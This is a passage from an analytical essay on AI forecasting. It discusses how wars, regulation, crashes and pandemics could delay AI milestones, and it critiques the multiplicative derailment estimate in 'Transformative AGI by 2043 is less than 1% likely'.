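| 2027 | 10% | 9 years | 0.9 years |
| 2028 | 9% | 4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2029 | 8% | 1 year | 0.1 years |
| Total | 27% | | 1.4 years |

Multiplying the 27% total risk by the nine-year delay would give 2.4 years, which is too high because a later war has less time to delay the milestone. A war that did lasting damage but left some production outside Taiwan growing would also cause a shorter delay than a permanent freeze.

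The late tail of a published forecast may already include some slowdowns. The AI Futures Project says its distributions stretch far into the future partly because growth in compute and staff slows over time in its model. Lifland extends the tail further to allow for unknown problems. A forecaster who then adds an ordinary investment slowdown could count part of it twice, but a war or a government pause would not already be included.

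### Multiplying the risks of derailment

The best-known forecast to include shocks, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), used a different method. It listed ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. Five of the conditions were that shocks would not derail progress.

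| Possible cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War, such as an invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |
| All five | 38% |

The final estimate was 0.4%. It was low mostly because of the five technical conditions, which alone gave only about 1%, rather than the derailment risks. Those technical estimates look far too low after the progress of the past three years, but that progress is little evidence about the risk of war or regulation.

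The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that he didn't understand what the 70% for war was a probability of, or why the authors multiplied it with the rest. A war usually delays AI without making it impossible. In reply to a related objection, the authors said that losing TSMC would probably delay AI by a few years, which might have an even chance of pushing it past 2043 if it would otherwise arrive late in the period. On that reasoning, a 40% chance of war would lower the probability of success by only 20%. For a milestone expected in 2028, the same war would hardly affect the chance of reaching it by 2043.

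Another reader thought that AI progress, falling costs and chip production were strongly correlated, so multiplying their probabilities would make the result too low. The authors agreed about the correlation but said they had allowed for it. Their 46% chance of enough chip production, for example, assumed that the earlier conditions held, and would otherwise have been much lower. This is a good answer in principle, because conditional probabilities can be multiplied even when events are correlated, but it is hard to apply consistently. Another critic found a 30% risk from war reasonable while chip production remains concentrated in Taiwan, but not once production has expanded massively elsewhere, as the calculation assumes by that stage.

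Shocks can also occur together. With a 20% risk of war and a 30% risk of a crash, the chance of avoiding both is 56% if the two are independent (0.8 × 0.7), but 70% if any war would also cause a crash. Their delays overlap too, because a laboratory that can't buy chips during a war loses little more when investors stop funding its chip purchases.

A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called the argument unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to go right. For instance, AI might have an enormous effect before it learned as quickly as a person, and automated research could then help supply the missing abilities. The paper acknowledges that a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. For shocks that only cause delays, it is clearer to estimate how likely each one is at each date and how many years of delay it would cause,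 as in the Taiwan example.

### What would settle it

The AI Futures Project could rerun the 2027 and 2029 freezes with its newest settings, which would show how much the delays have shrunk as its dates have moved earlier. China may provide a real-world test after the February 2027 deadline for chip rental licences. If a Chinese laboratory lost half its research compute, the formula would predict progress about 1.7 times slower than at a domestic rival whose compute stayed flat. Both could copy American work, so comparing them would be fairer than a comparison with the frontier. A much smaller gap would mean software makes up for lost compute better than the model assumes.

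Better measurements of software progress would narrow the estimates sooner. If Anthropic published the estimates of algorithmic progress that it redacted from METR's report, along with the experiment compute behind them, forecasters could estimate ζ and β from a lab's records instead of polls.
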